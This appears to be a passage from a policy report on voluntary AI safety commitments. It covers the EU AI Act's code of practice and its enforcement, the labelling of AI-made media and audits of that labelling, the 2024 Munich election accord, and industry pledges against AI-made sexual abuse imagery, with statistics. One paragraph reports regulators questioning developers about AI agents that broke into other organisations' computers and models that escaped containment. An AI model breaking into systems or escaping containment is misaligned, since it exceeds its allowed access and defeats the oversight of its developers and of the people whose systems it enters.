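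The company must also decide who is responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four jobs: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the example, a board committee might oversee the cyber risk, one executive own it, a separate team track it, and internal auditors check that the other three are doing their jobs. Assurance would be new for many developers, judging by the low grades SaferAI gave them for internal audit. The guidance came out in late October 2026, well over a year after the first companies signed the code.

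### The harms left to the developer's judgement

The code says developers must assess the risks of cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each developer must also consider other risks its model poses to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which of them are systemic.

The second draft had required companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to a list of optional risks. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing threats to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. The final text is a compromise that requires companies to at least consider such risks.

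That may not achieve much. If thousands of employers screen job applicants with one company's model, the company has to consider discrimination. It could then conclude that older and weaker models discriminate just as much, so the risk doesn't meet the Act's definition, which requires it to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The company would have followed the code without measuring how many people its model had wrongly rejected. The chairs couldn't legally widen a definition that the EU's legislators had written.

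The code partly addresses interactions between different companies' systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the code lists coordination failures and collusion between AI systems among the sources of risk. The code also encourages signatories to share evaluation methods. But each Model Report covers the risks from one developer's model, and no signatory has to estimate harms that build up across the market.

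Officials may still push companies to look further. In November 2026, the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts discussed the scope of its first work, which includes "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that the code had 26 initial signatories. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list includes no major Chinese developer.

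xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the law on transparency and copyright.

Meta, the only member of the Frontier Model Forum to refuse to sign the code, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The US administration also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

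Refusing to sign has less effect than it did in Seoul, because Meta and the Chinese developers still have to obey the Act when they put models on the EU market. They give up only a simpler way of proving that they comply. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reported that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code.

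Signing the code does not protect a company from prosecution. The code's safety chapter says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* says that complying with the code gives a "presumption of conformity", but this seems too generous, because the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office still prefers to start with technical meetings with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". If these meetings fail, the Commission can demand information, test a model, order safeguards or have it withdrawn. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion,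 that is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The evaluation unit is small for its job. It had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the chairs of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

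OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about the agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Both had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Commission was asking them about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the escape had affected the EU, and what they had changed since. It had announced no fine or recall by early December.

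The Act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the escapes, though the exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. The code's signatories, however, accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. If the lawyers are right, that promise is no easier to enforce than a Seoul commitment.

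In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

### What companies have done differently

In 2025, researchers at SaferAI compared the third draft's safety measures with documents from more than a dozen companies. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. But CSET judged that the final version of the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". These findings can both be true, since a company may mention outside testing in a policy without doing it as thoroughly as the code requires. Neither comparison measures what companies changed after signing.

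In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The description doesn't show that the code changed those practices, many of which may be older than the code. Mistral is harder to judge because it signed the full code but had published no safety framework by mid-2026. It may have given one to the AI Office privately, or it may believe that the safety chapter doesn't apply to its models.

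Training data summaries offer the best comparison over time, and they suggest that the law mattered more than the code. Since August 2025, every provider has had to publish one for each new model, whether or not it signed the code. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that three signatories had released new models without a proper summary. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) still found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. Small open-source teams had published theirs, so it was possible to comply.

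The Commission's enforcement powers then took effect. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in early August, including some from OpenAI and Google. xAI had also published one for Grok 4.5, according to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, although it had refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. The prospect of fines is the most likely reason these summaries appeared, since signing had not been enough to produce them and xAI published one without signing those chapters.

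The summaries were poor. Most earned about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. None listed the specific websites the company had crawled, although the template asks for them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax.

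## Labelling synthetic media and the 2024 election accord

The EU has a second code of practice, for marking and labelling AI-generated content. It addresses doubt about whether any picture or recording is real, a harm that the code for general-purpose models barely touches. This harm is cumulative. A fake video of a flooded high street might fool a few thousand people for an afternoon, but people who have seen hundreds of such fakes, made with a dozen companies' tools, may not believe the next video of a real flood.

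In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick reported an experiment in which about 2,000 people in Britain watched versions of a Barack Obama deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person). The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than misled, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less.

Doubt also helps people who want to deny something true. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians gained by calling a real scandal fake when participants had read about the scandal, but not when participants had seen it on video. The experiments took place before realistic video generators were widely available, so video may have lost some of its credibility since.

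### How a signed record works

The main technical standard for content provenance, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, teamed up to develop it in 2021. The coalition now has hundreds of members, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and Nikon.

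An image generator that follows the standard writes a short record into each picture's metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. The record names the tool and states that AI made the picture. The generator also calculates and adds a hash, a long number that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then signs the record with a cryptographic key that only the generator's owner holds.

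Anyone with the right software can check the result. Repainting a face means the hash no longer matches the picture, and changing "AI" to "camera" in the record makes the signature fail. An editing program that supports the standard keeps the old record and adds a new signed one, so a news photograph might carry one record from the camera and another from the program that cropped it. A platform can then show viewers a summary. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes how LinkedIn puts a "CR" badge on such images and Meta uses an "AI Info" icon.

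A valid provenance record shows who signed a file, but a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake on a screen. The bigger weakness is that deleting a record is much easier than forging one, and a file without its record looks like the billions of ordinary files that never had one.

### How an invisible watermark differs

An invisible watermark is part of the image itself. The generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, explain that some systems add the pattern to a finished image, while others build it in from the start. Diffusion models, for example, make an image by gradually removing random noise, and a developer can hide the pattern in the starting noise.

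A screenshot loses a picture's metadata, but a good watermark may survive it. A watermark usually holds very little information, perhaps only which company's system made the picture. But it can also hold a number that leads to a stored copy of the full metadata, so the two methods work better together.

Watermarks are harder to detect than metadata, because each company's detector generally finds only that company's watermark. In 2025 OpenAI kept the detector for its video generator, Sora, for internal use. Publishing a detector lets journalists check suspicious videos, but it also lets forgers keep altering a video until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

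### One video, four chances to lose the label

Suppose someone used Sora in October 2025 to make a video of a mayor taking a bribe, trimmed it in an editing app and posted it on a social network, where a stranger watched it.

| Step | What should happen | How the label can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Sora adds a signed record, an invisible watermark and a visible logo | The version for software developers added neither the logo nor the record |
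| Editor | The app keeps the record and adds its own | The app doesn't support the standard and saves a file without a record, or a website removes the logo |
| Upload | The platform reads the record and keeps it | The platform strips metadata to save bandwidth or protect privacy |
| Viewer | A clear label appears with the video | The platform uses the record only internally, or puts the label where few people look |

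If the stranger downloads the video and posts it on another network, the label has to survive the last two steps again.

If each of the four steps preserves the label 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 41 per cent of videos reach the viewer with a label (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A company that makes its own step perfect raises that to only 51 per cent, and if any step always fails, the total is zero. So a generator gains little from marking its output if platforms discard the marks, and a platform gains little from checking for marks that most generators don't add.

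Partial labelling could make some fakes more convincing. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe false headlines without them. Viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI videos might similarly assume that an unlabelled video is real.

### What the audits found

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested the first step, generation, on 50 widely used image generators. They gave most of them two prompts, one for a picture of a PhD student and one for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they searched the images, the companies' documentation and any public code for marks. They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, though five of those marked only some of their images.

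Eight of the ten systems from companies that had built their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 were apps and websites built on a few models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Marks that a model's developer used did not automatically carry over to these apps and websites.

Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems added one, and five of those let users avoid it, for instance by paying. The study could test for a watermark only if a detector was public, so it may have missed some. But the result fits the companies' incentives, since many customers want pictures that don't look artificial.

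The Washington Post posted one Sora video on eight social platforms as a test. All eight removed the video's Content Credentials. Only YouTube labelled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. One video is a tiny sample, but it shows that none of the eight fully supported the standard on its default settings. Several of the companies that own these platforms sit on the C2PA steering committee.

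In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published a larger audit. It had made 516 posts containing AI images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

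A second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Every platform had improved except Instagram, which labelled only 15 of 105 images.

Some failures came from companies using different labels. Meta's AI tool labelled its images as AI-made in an older metadata field maintained by IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Instagram could read this label, but IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't recognise some of the images as AI-made. Meta helps to run C2PA, so it could have solved the problem by adding that group's Content Credentials to its images.

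The companies told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress, and the improvement in five months partly supports them. But the tests were easy, because the auditors used well-known generators and weren't trying to hide anything. A forger could choose one of the 31 systems in which Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark, or download an open model and switch its watermark off. Labelling can reduce accidental confusion among ordinary users, but protection against determined deception depends on the system with the weakest labelling.

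The detectors are no stronger. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detection tools from 13 companies, found them for six of the companies, and fooled all but one of the tools.

Even a labelling system that worked perfectly would have a drawback. Arosha Bandara of the Open University, who studies AI labels, warned in The Washington Post of a future in which people mistrust every photograph until someone proves it real. A bystander who filmed police violence on an old phone would then have no signed record to prove the footage was genuine.

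### The Munich accord

Several of these companies had promised to label AI content before, including in a 2023 commitment to the White House. They promised again on 16 February 2024, when 20 companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference. Another seven joined later. The 27 signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and the chip designer Arm. The image generator Midjourney was not among the first 20.

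The accord's full title limited it to the 2024 elections. It covered deceptive AI audio, video and images of candidates and election officials, and fakes that misinformed people about how to vote. It didn't cover text, so a chatbot that gave the wrong polling date in writing was outside its scope. The companies made eight promises:

1. Develop tools such as watermarks and metadata to limit deceptive content.
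2. Assess their AI models for risks to elections.
3. Try to detect deceptive content on their platforms.
4. Respond to it, for example with labels or added context.
5. Share tools and good practice with each other.
6. Tell the public about their policies and progress.
7. Work with civil society groups and academics.
8. Help the public learn to recognise AI content.

The accord set no deadlines or measures of success. Companies promised openness but did not have to file reports, and nobody had the right to audit them. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggested that this vagueness helped attract such different companies. Meta's Nick Clegg defended the flexibility, saying each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies".

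Many of those policies already existed, so the companies were partly promising what they already did, as with the White House commitments. According to OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), on the day of the accord Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI content, and OpenAI already banned the use of its tools for political campaigning. A week earlier, Meta had announced that it would label images from other companies' generators.

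### What the companies reported

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, assessed the accord a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It used three sets of company statements: replies to a May 2024 letter from Senator Mark Warner, updates on the accord's website that September, and answers to its own questions in December. It found that 85 per cent of companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half posted an update or answered the centre. Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

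On average, the responses covered about two-thirds of the eight promises, and many were vague. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't explain what they did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group without describing any contribution to it.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each promise as met, partly met, or not met or not reported, and accepted every company claim as true. It rated Google's work on public education as partly met based on the company's website update, but fully met based on its letter to Warner, because the letter listed specific projects and a €25 million contribution. Companies that had sent no report received 65.5 per cent of the lowest ratings.

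Like the White House scores, the ratings therefore reflect companies' openness more than their conduct. The centre recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors. This would avoid a weakness of the ISO certificates that AI companies buy, which is that each company chooses its own auditor.

### Why a quiet 2024 doesn't prove much

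Deepfakes had little visible effect on the 2024 elections. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, attributed this partly to the policies of AI companies and governments.

The fakes that researchers found suggest other explanations. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, which the magazine *WIRED* had collected from around the world. Half weren't meant to deceive anyone. For the rest, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI and concluded that it would have been cheap. Someone could, for example, hire an impressionist or put a false caption on an old video. If so, AI fakes may have been few because people who wanted to mislead voters didn't need them, and even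 an accord that stopped every AI fake might have prevented little deception.

Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's major elections. The figure comes from a signatory, and fact-checkers see only a fraction of what people post, but it is consistent with the other counts. None of these counts can include fakes that nobody recognised or that people shared only in private messages.

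There is better evidence that companies blocked some fakes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US candidates in the month before the November election. But OpenAI had announced the rule behind these refusals in January, a month before the accord was signed in Munich. X signed the accord but still offered its users the chatbot Grok, which from August 2024 readily made realistic pictures of Trump and Harris, so people whom ChatGPT refused could use Grok instead.

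In January 2024, before the accord, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received the year's best-known election fake, a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. None of the labelling tools would have helped, because a phone call has nowhere to display a label. The US communications regulator later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million under existing law.

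Frazier may still be partly right, because the accord and the attention around it could have made some companies more careful. But one would expect few harmful fakes either way.

### The 2026 midterms

By the next US national elections, in November 2026, campaigns were using AI openly. The Wesleyan Media Project had counted 33 political ads made or enhanced with AI in May and at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Its researchers consider this an undercount because they found the ads by searching news reports and AI disclaimers and by watching for signs of AI in the ads they track. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the final total of $187 million at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent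 about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. About 90 per cent of the 2026 ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

These figures don't measure deception, since they include ads with an AI-made cartoon or background. They also include the money paid to show the ads, which would have been much the same with human actors. The lack of disclosure is more worrying. More than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made them, according to a report cited in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). No federal rule requires such a notice. More than 30 states have passed laws, most often requiring a disclaimer on deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but those laws don't cover every AI video.

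Dale Leal (2026) noted in late October, in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, that it was too early to know whether the ads had changed votes. But the ads help explain why 2024 was quiet. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns were wary of AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly. In June, PolitiFact reported that this was changing, and quoted an analyst who thought the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had made the practice seem normal. Fear of a bad reaction may therefore have restrained campaigns in 2024 more than anything the technology companies signed.

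The Munich accord also did little about this kind of use. It was aimed at people who deceive voters secretly, and a campaign that puts its own name on an AI ad doesn't fit that description well. As more such ads appear, voters have more reason to doubt genuine recordings of candidates, whether or not any single ad is misleading.

### What EU law changed

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has legally required providers of new systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake, such as a European political party running a fake video of an opponent, must label it visibly, though the rules are lighter for art and satire. The maximum fine is the same as for providers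 of general-purpose models.

Before August, a company that marked the pictures its image generator made risked losing customers to one that didn't. Now every company selling image generators in the EU must mark their output, and open-source systems aren't exempt.

Six independent experts drafted the code of practice, which came out on 10 June 2026. The code calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark because no single technique is reliable enough. IPTC (2026) points out that only C2PA currently fits the code's description of the metadata, although the code doesn't name it. Signatories also agree to offer a free detector and not to remove existing marks from content that users feed into their systems. They must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that a fact-checker no longer has to try each company's tool.

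As with the code for general-purpose models, signing is voluntary but makes it easier to prove compliance. The European Commission leaves national authorities to judge other methods case by case. By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. According to the European Commission (2026), they include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, which had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. The list doesn't include Midjourney, Stability AI or xAI, though the law still binds them.

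There are early signs of changed behaviour. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models. The White House commitments had not covered text. It will be harder to enforce the rules against small providers. Of the 40 providers whose location Rijsbosch and colleagues checked, only three were in the EU, and an authority may struggle to fine the maker of an obscure phone app on another continent.

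Unusually for these arrangements, researchers can measure the effect, because Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection software and the images they collected before the duty began. Anyone could test the same 50 systems again and compare the result with the earlier figure of 38 per cent. A large rise among companies that never signed the code would suggest that the law caused it.

The law does much less about the upload step, where The Washington Post's video lost its record on all eight platforms. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that a platform that only hosts other people's content generally has no duties under Article 50. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission's final guidelines confirm this. A private person who posts a fake for fun usually has no duties under the article either.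 The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so.

California has addressed the gap more directly. A law that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to check uploads for provenance data and show it to users, and bars them from knowingly removing it. As signed, the law applies to them from January 2027.

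## Pledges against AI-made sexual abuse imagery

Companies have promised to stop their tools from producing sexual images of adults who did not consent and child sexual abuse material, which is illegal in most countries. They have also promised to remove such images when people share them. The promises go further than labelling because a fake nude can humiliate a woman even if everyone knows that AI made it.

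AI-made sexual abuse imagery is the clearest weakest-link harm in AI. If one service refuses a request, the user can go to another, as in the example of the ten image generators, or run an open model on their own computer, where no company can see what they do.

### The Safety by Design principles

In April 2024 two US nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, brought AI companies together behind Safety by Design, a set of principles that deals only with sexual harm to children. Thorn (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI as signatories, along with three smaller companies, Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic. xAI and Midjourney aren't on the list.

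The principles cover a model's development, its release and the period afterwards. Under the principles, companies keep abuse material out of the training data and test whether the model can produce it during development. Before release, they add safeguards, and websites that host other people's models check those models first. After release, companies report abuse, keep the safeguards up to date and stop their services from spreading tools made to produce abuse material. These commitments are far more concrete than the 2023 promise to the White House to protect children. Testing is legally risky because producing child abuse material is generally a crime, even for a tester.

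Signatories also promised to publish their progress. Thorn's early reports covered only the three smaller companies, and Thorn did not verify what they told it. Metaphysic had the easiest job because it let only its own employees use its models. Civitai had the hardest job because it hosts thousands of models made by its users. It said that by January 2025 it had detected over 252,000 prompts that broke its rules, banned 17,436 accounts and removed 183 models adapted to produce child abuse material. But it still wasn't checking new models before hosting them, a gap Thorn had pointed out in July 2024.

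Invoke reported 73 forbidden prompts in October 2024 and 2,822 in January 2025. Between those months, it replaced an outside company's monitoring tool with its own. Better detection probably explains most of the rise. Neither figure measures how many abusive images got through.

### Cleaning the training data

The best-known change to training data began before the pledge, in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected items of child abuse material in LAION-5B. Developers had used this public list of nearly six billion web images to train models such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it within days. In August 2024 LAION released a version without 2,236 links that child protection groups and the Stanford researchers had helped identify.

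LAION had not signed Safety by Design, so the credit for the cleaning belongs mostly to the Stanford study and the alarm it caused. The cleaning also came too late for models people had already downloaded. Runway removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face that same August, but it couldn't remove the copies people already had.

There is some evidence that Amazon, a signatory, checked its own data. In 2025 its AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports of possible abuse material in training datasets to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports for the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that Amazon's reports contained no information that could help find an offender or a victim. All other companies together reported just over 12,000 cases in training data. They may have had cleaner data or searched less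 thoroughly.

### The White House commitments of September 2024

In May 2024 the Biden administration asked payment firms, app stores, cloud providers and others to act against image-based sexual abuse, in White House's *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024). That September it announced three promises about AI models, which White House (2024) sets out with the names of the organisations that made each one:

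| Promise | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Source training data responsibly and guard it against sexual abuse imagery | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Test models repeatedly during development so that they don't produce such imagery | The same, except Common Crawl |
| Remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model" | The same, except Common Crawl |

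Unlike in 2023, the promises varied with each organisation's role. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages for others to use, made only the promises that an organisation without a model can keep. Removing nude images is also a specific step that an auditor with access to the data could check. The condition attached to it lets companies avoid this step, but it has a purpose, since a model for medical images may need nude images.

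The first two promises closely follow the wording of Safety by Design, which Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had already adopted. For those companies, the main addition was protection for adults. Google and Meta, which had also signed Safety by Design, made none of the three promises.

The announcement also listed steps by companies that don't build image generators. The payment services Cash App and Square were cutting off businesses that produce or publish abusive images. GitHub, where programmers share code, had banned tools designed for making such images. Other items were existing policies, such as Meta's ban on advertisements for these tools.

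The commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims, told The 19th (2024) that large technology companies had been making such resolutions for a decade while their platforms spread the material. Three advocacy groups released a wider set of principles the same day, but Elon Musk's social network X did not take part, according to Tech.co's *X Absent as Big Tech & Biden Look to End Sexually Violent Imagery*.

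### Lantern

An offender banned from one platform can open an account on another. The industry's Tech Coalition launched the Lantern programme in 2023 to address this problem. When a member company finds child sexual exploitation, it deals with the case on its own service and then shares a "signal", such as a web address, an account name or the hash of an image. Other members look for a match on their services and decide for themselves what to do.

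Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case in which Meta found a network that seemed to be selling abuse material and shared what it knew. Block, the company behind Cash App, then identified and closed 18 linked payment accounts. Block would have struggled to recognise those payments without Meta's information. Police later made several arrests.

Lantern had 31 members at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions. Members shared 983,602 signals that year. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the Tech Coalition publishes these figures every year, so outsiders can compare the 2025 figures with those in its *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

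| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members that reported results | 9 | 21 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted against | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Action against accounts fell by 69 per cent and action against web addresses by 80 per cent, even though more than twice as many companies reported results. The Tech Coalition puts these falls in the context of the programme's growth and changing patterns of abuse. One or two very large removals in 2024 could also explain them. Members report results voluntarily, so the totals are minimums, and changes from year to year may partly reflect which members reported.

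Lantern suits older kinds of abuse better than AI-made images. Hashes help find copies of pictures that someone has already identified, but a newly generated picture isn't on any hash list. Members also share keywords and AI prompts, which made up about 3 per cent of the signals shared in 2025.

The consultancy BSR, which reviewed Lantern's effects on human rights, noted that offenders may move to smaller platforms with fewer moderators. Lantern can help those platforms if they join. BSR also warned that a mistaken signal could cause an innocent person to lose accounts on several services at once.

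### Has the amount of abuse imagery fallen?

No published count shows a fall in AI-made sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material and gets it removed, identified 6,310 realistic AI-made images in the first half of 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that this was 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025.

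The comparison leaves out video, and 2025 was an unusual year. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the charity found 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. That implies roughly 7,000 in 2024, when it found only 13 videos. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 still images for 2025, slightly more than the figure in the news reports. So still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from 13 to more than 3,400. The 2026 figure is high even compared with 2024, but comparing it with 2025 makes the increase look larger.

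The rate of increase also depends on the unit counted. IWF also counts reports, each of which can contain many images. Reports of AI-made material rose by 154 per cent in 2025, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 14 per cent figure for the same year is also correct, but it uses a different unit.

Reports from children themselves have also risen. In the first half of 2026, British children sent 420 reports to a removal service about sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* adds that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

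The American figures are larger and harder to interpret. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* put the number of reports connected with AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. By August 2026 NCMEC had changed the 2025 figure to "more than 400,000", apparently by leaving out Amazon's 1.1 million. Reports rose about 22-fold from 2024 to 2025 by the original figure and about sixfold by the revised one.

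Even the lower figure isn't a count of AI-made images. About half of those reports leave unclear how anyone used AI. About another 145,000 concern people who used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an existing abuse file. Only about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made material, and 30,000 concern attempts to generate it from an uploaded file.

US law affects the totals too. Companies must report child abuse material that they know about, but they don't have to search for it. In 2024 Congress extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, and trafficking reports rose by 323 per cent in 2025. NCMEC attributes this rise directly to the new law, which it says is exposing trafficking that was already happening.

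Companies also do a poor job of marking AI-made material. Between 2023 and 2025 NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-made images and videos, while companies marked about 11,000. In 2025 more than half of the reports from xAI, Invoke and Amazon's AI division lacked the information needed to work out where the offence happened, though NCMEC saw large improvements from xAI and Amazon in early 2026.

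Report totals are therefore a bad test of a pledge. They rise when a company keeps its promise and starts scanning, and fall when a company stops looking. The number of identified victims is harder to inflate. NCMEC knows of more than 275 in 2024 and 2025, many of them harmed by someone they knew, but that figure depends on which cases the police solve.

### What Grok did in eleven days

At the end of December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok let X users alter photographs of real people by typing a short instruction. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

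The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated a higher figure of about three million images in eleven days (AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, 2026). The figure included images of men and children, and its broad definition covered pictures of people in swimwear or underwear (The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). CCDH used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, then scaled up the result (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

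CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. This estimate is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower, even if the AI classified every picture correctly. Not all of the images would meet the legal definition of child abuse material. But even a small fraction of 23,000 would be a lot for one product in eleven days.

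xAI had signed neither Safety by Design nor the 2024 White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul commitments, but company safety frameworks deal with dangers such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks. So a company could join one of the best-known AI safety pledges and still have promised nothing about this.

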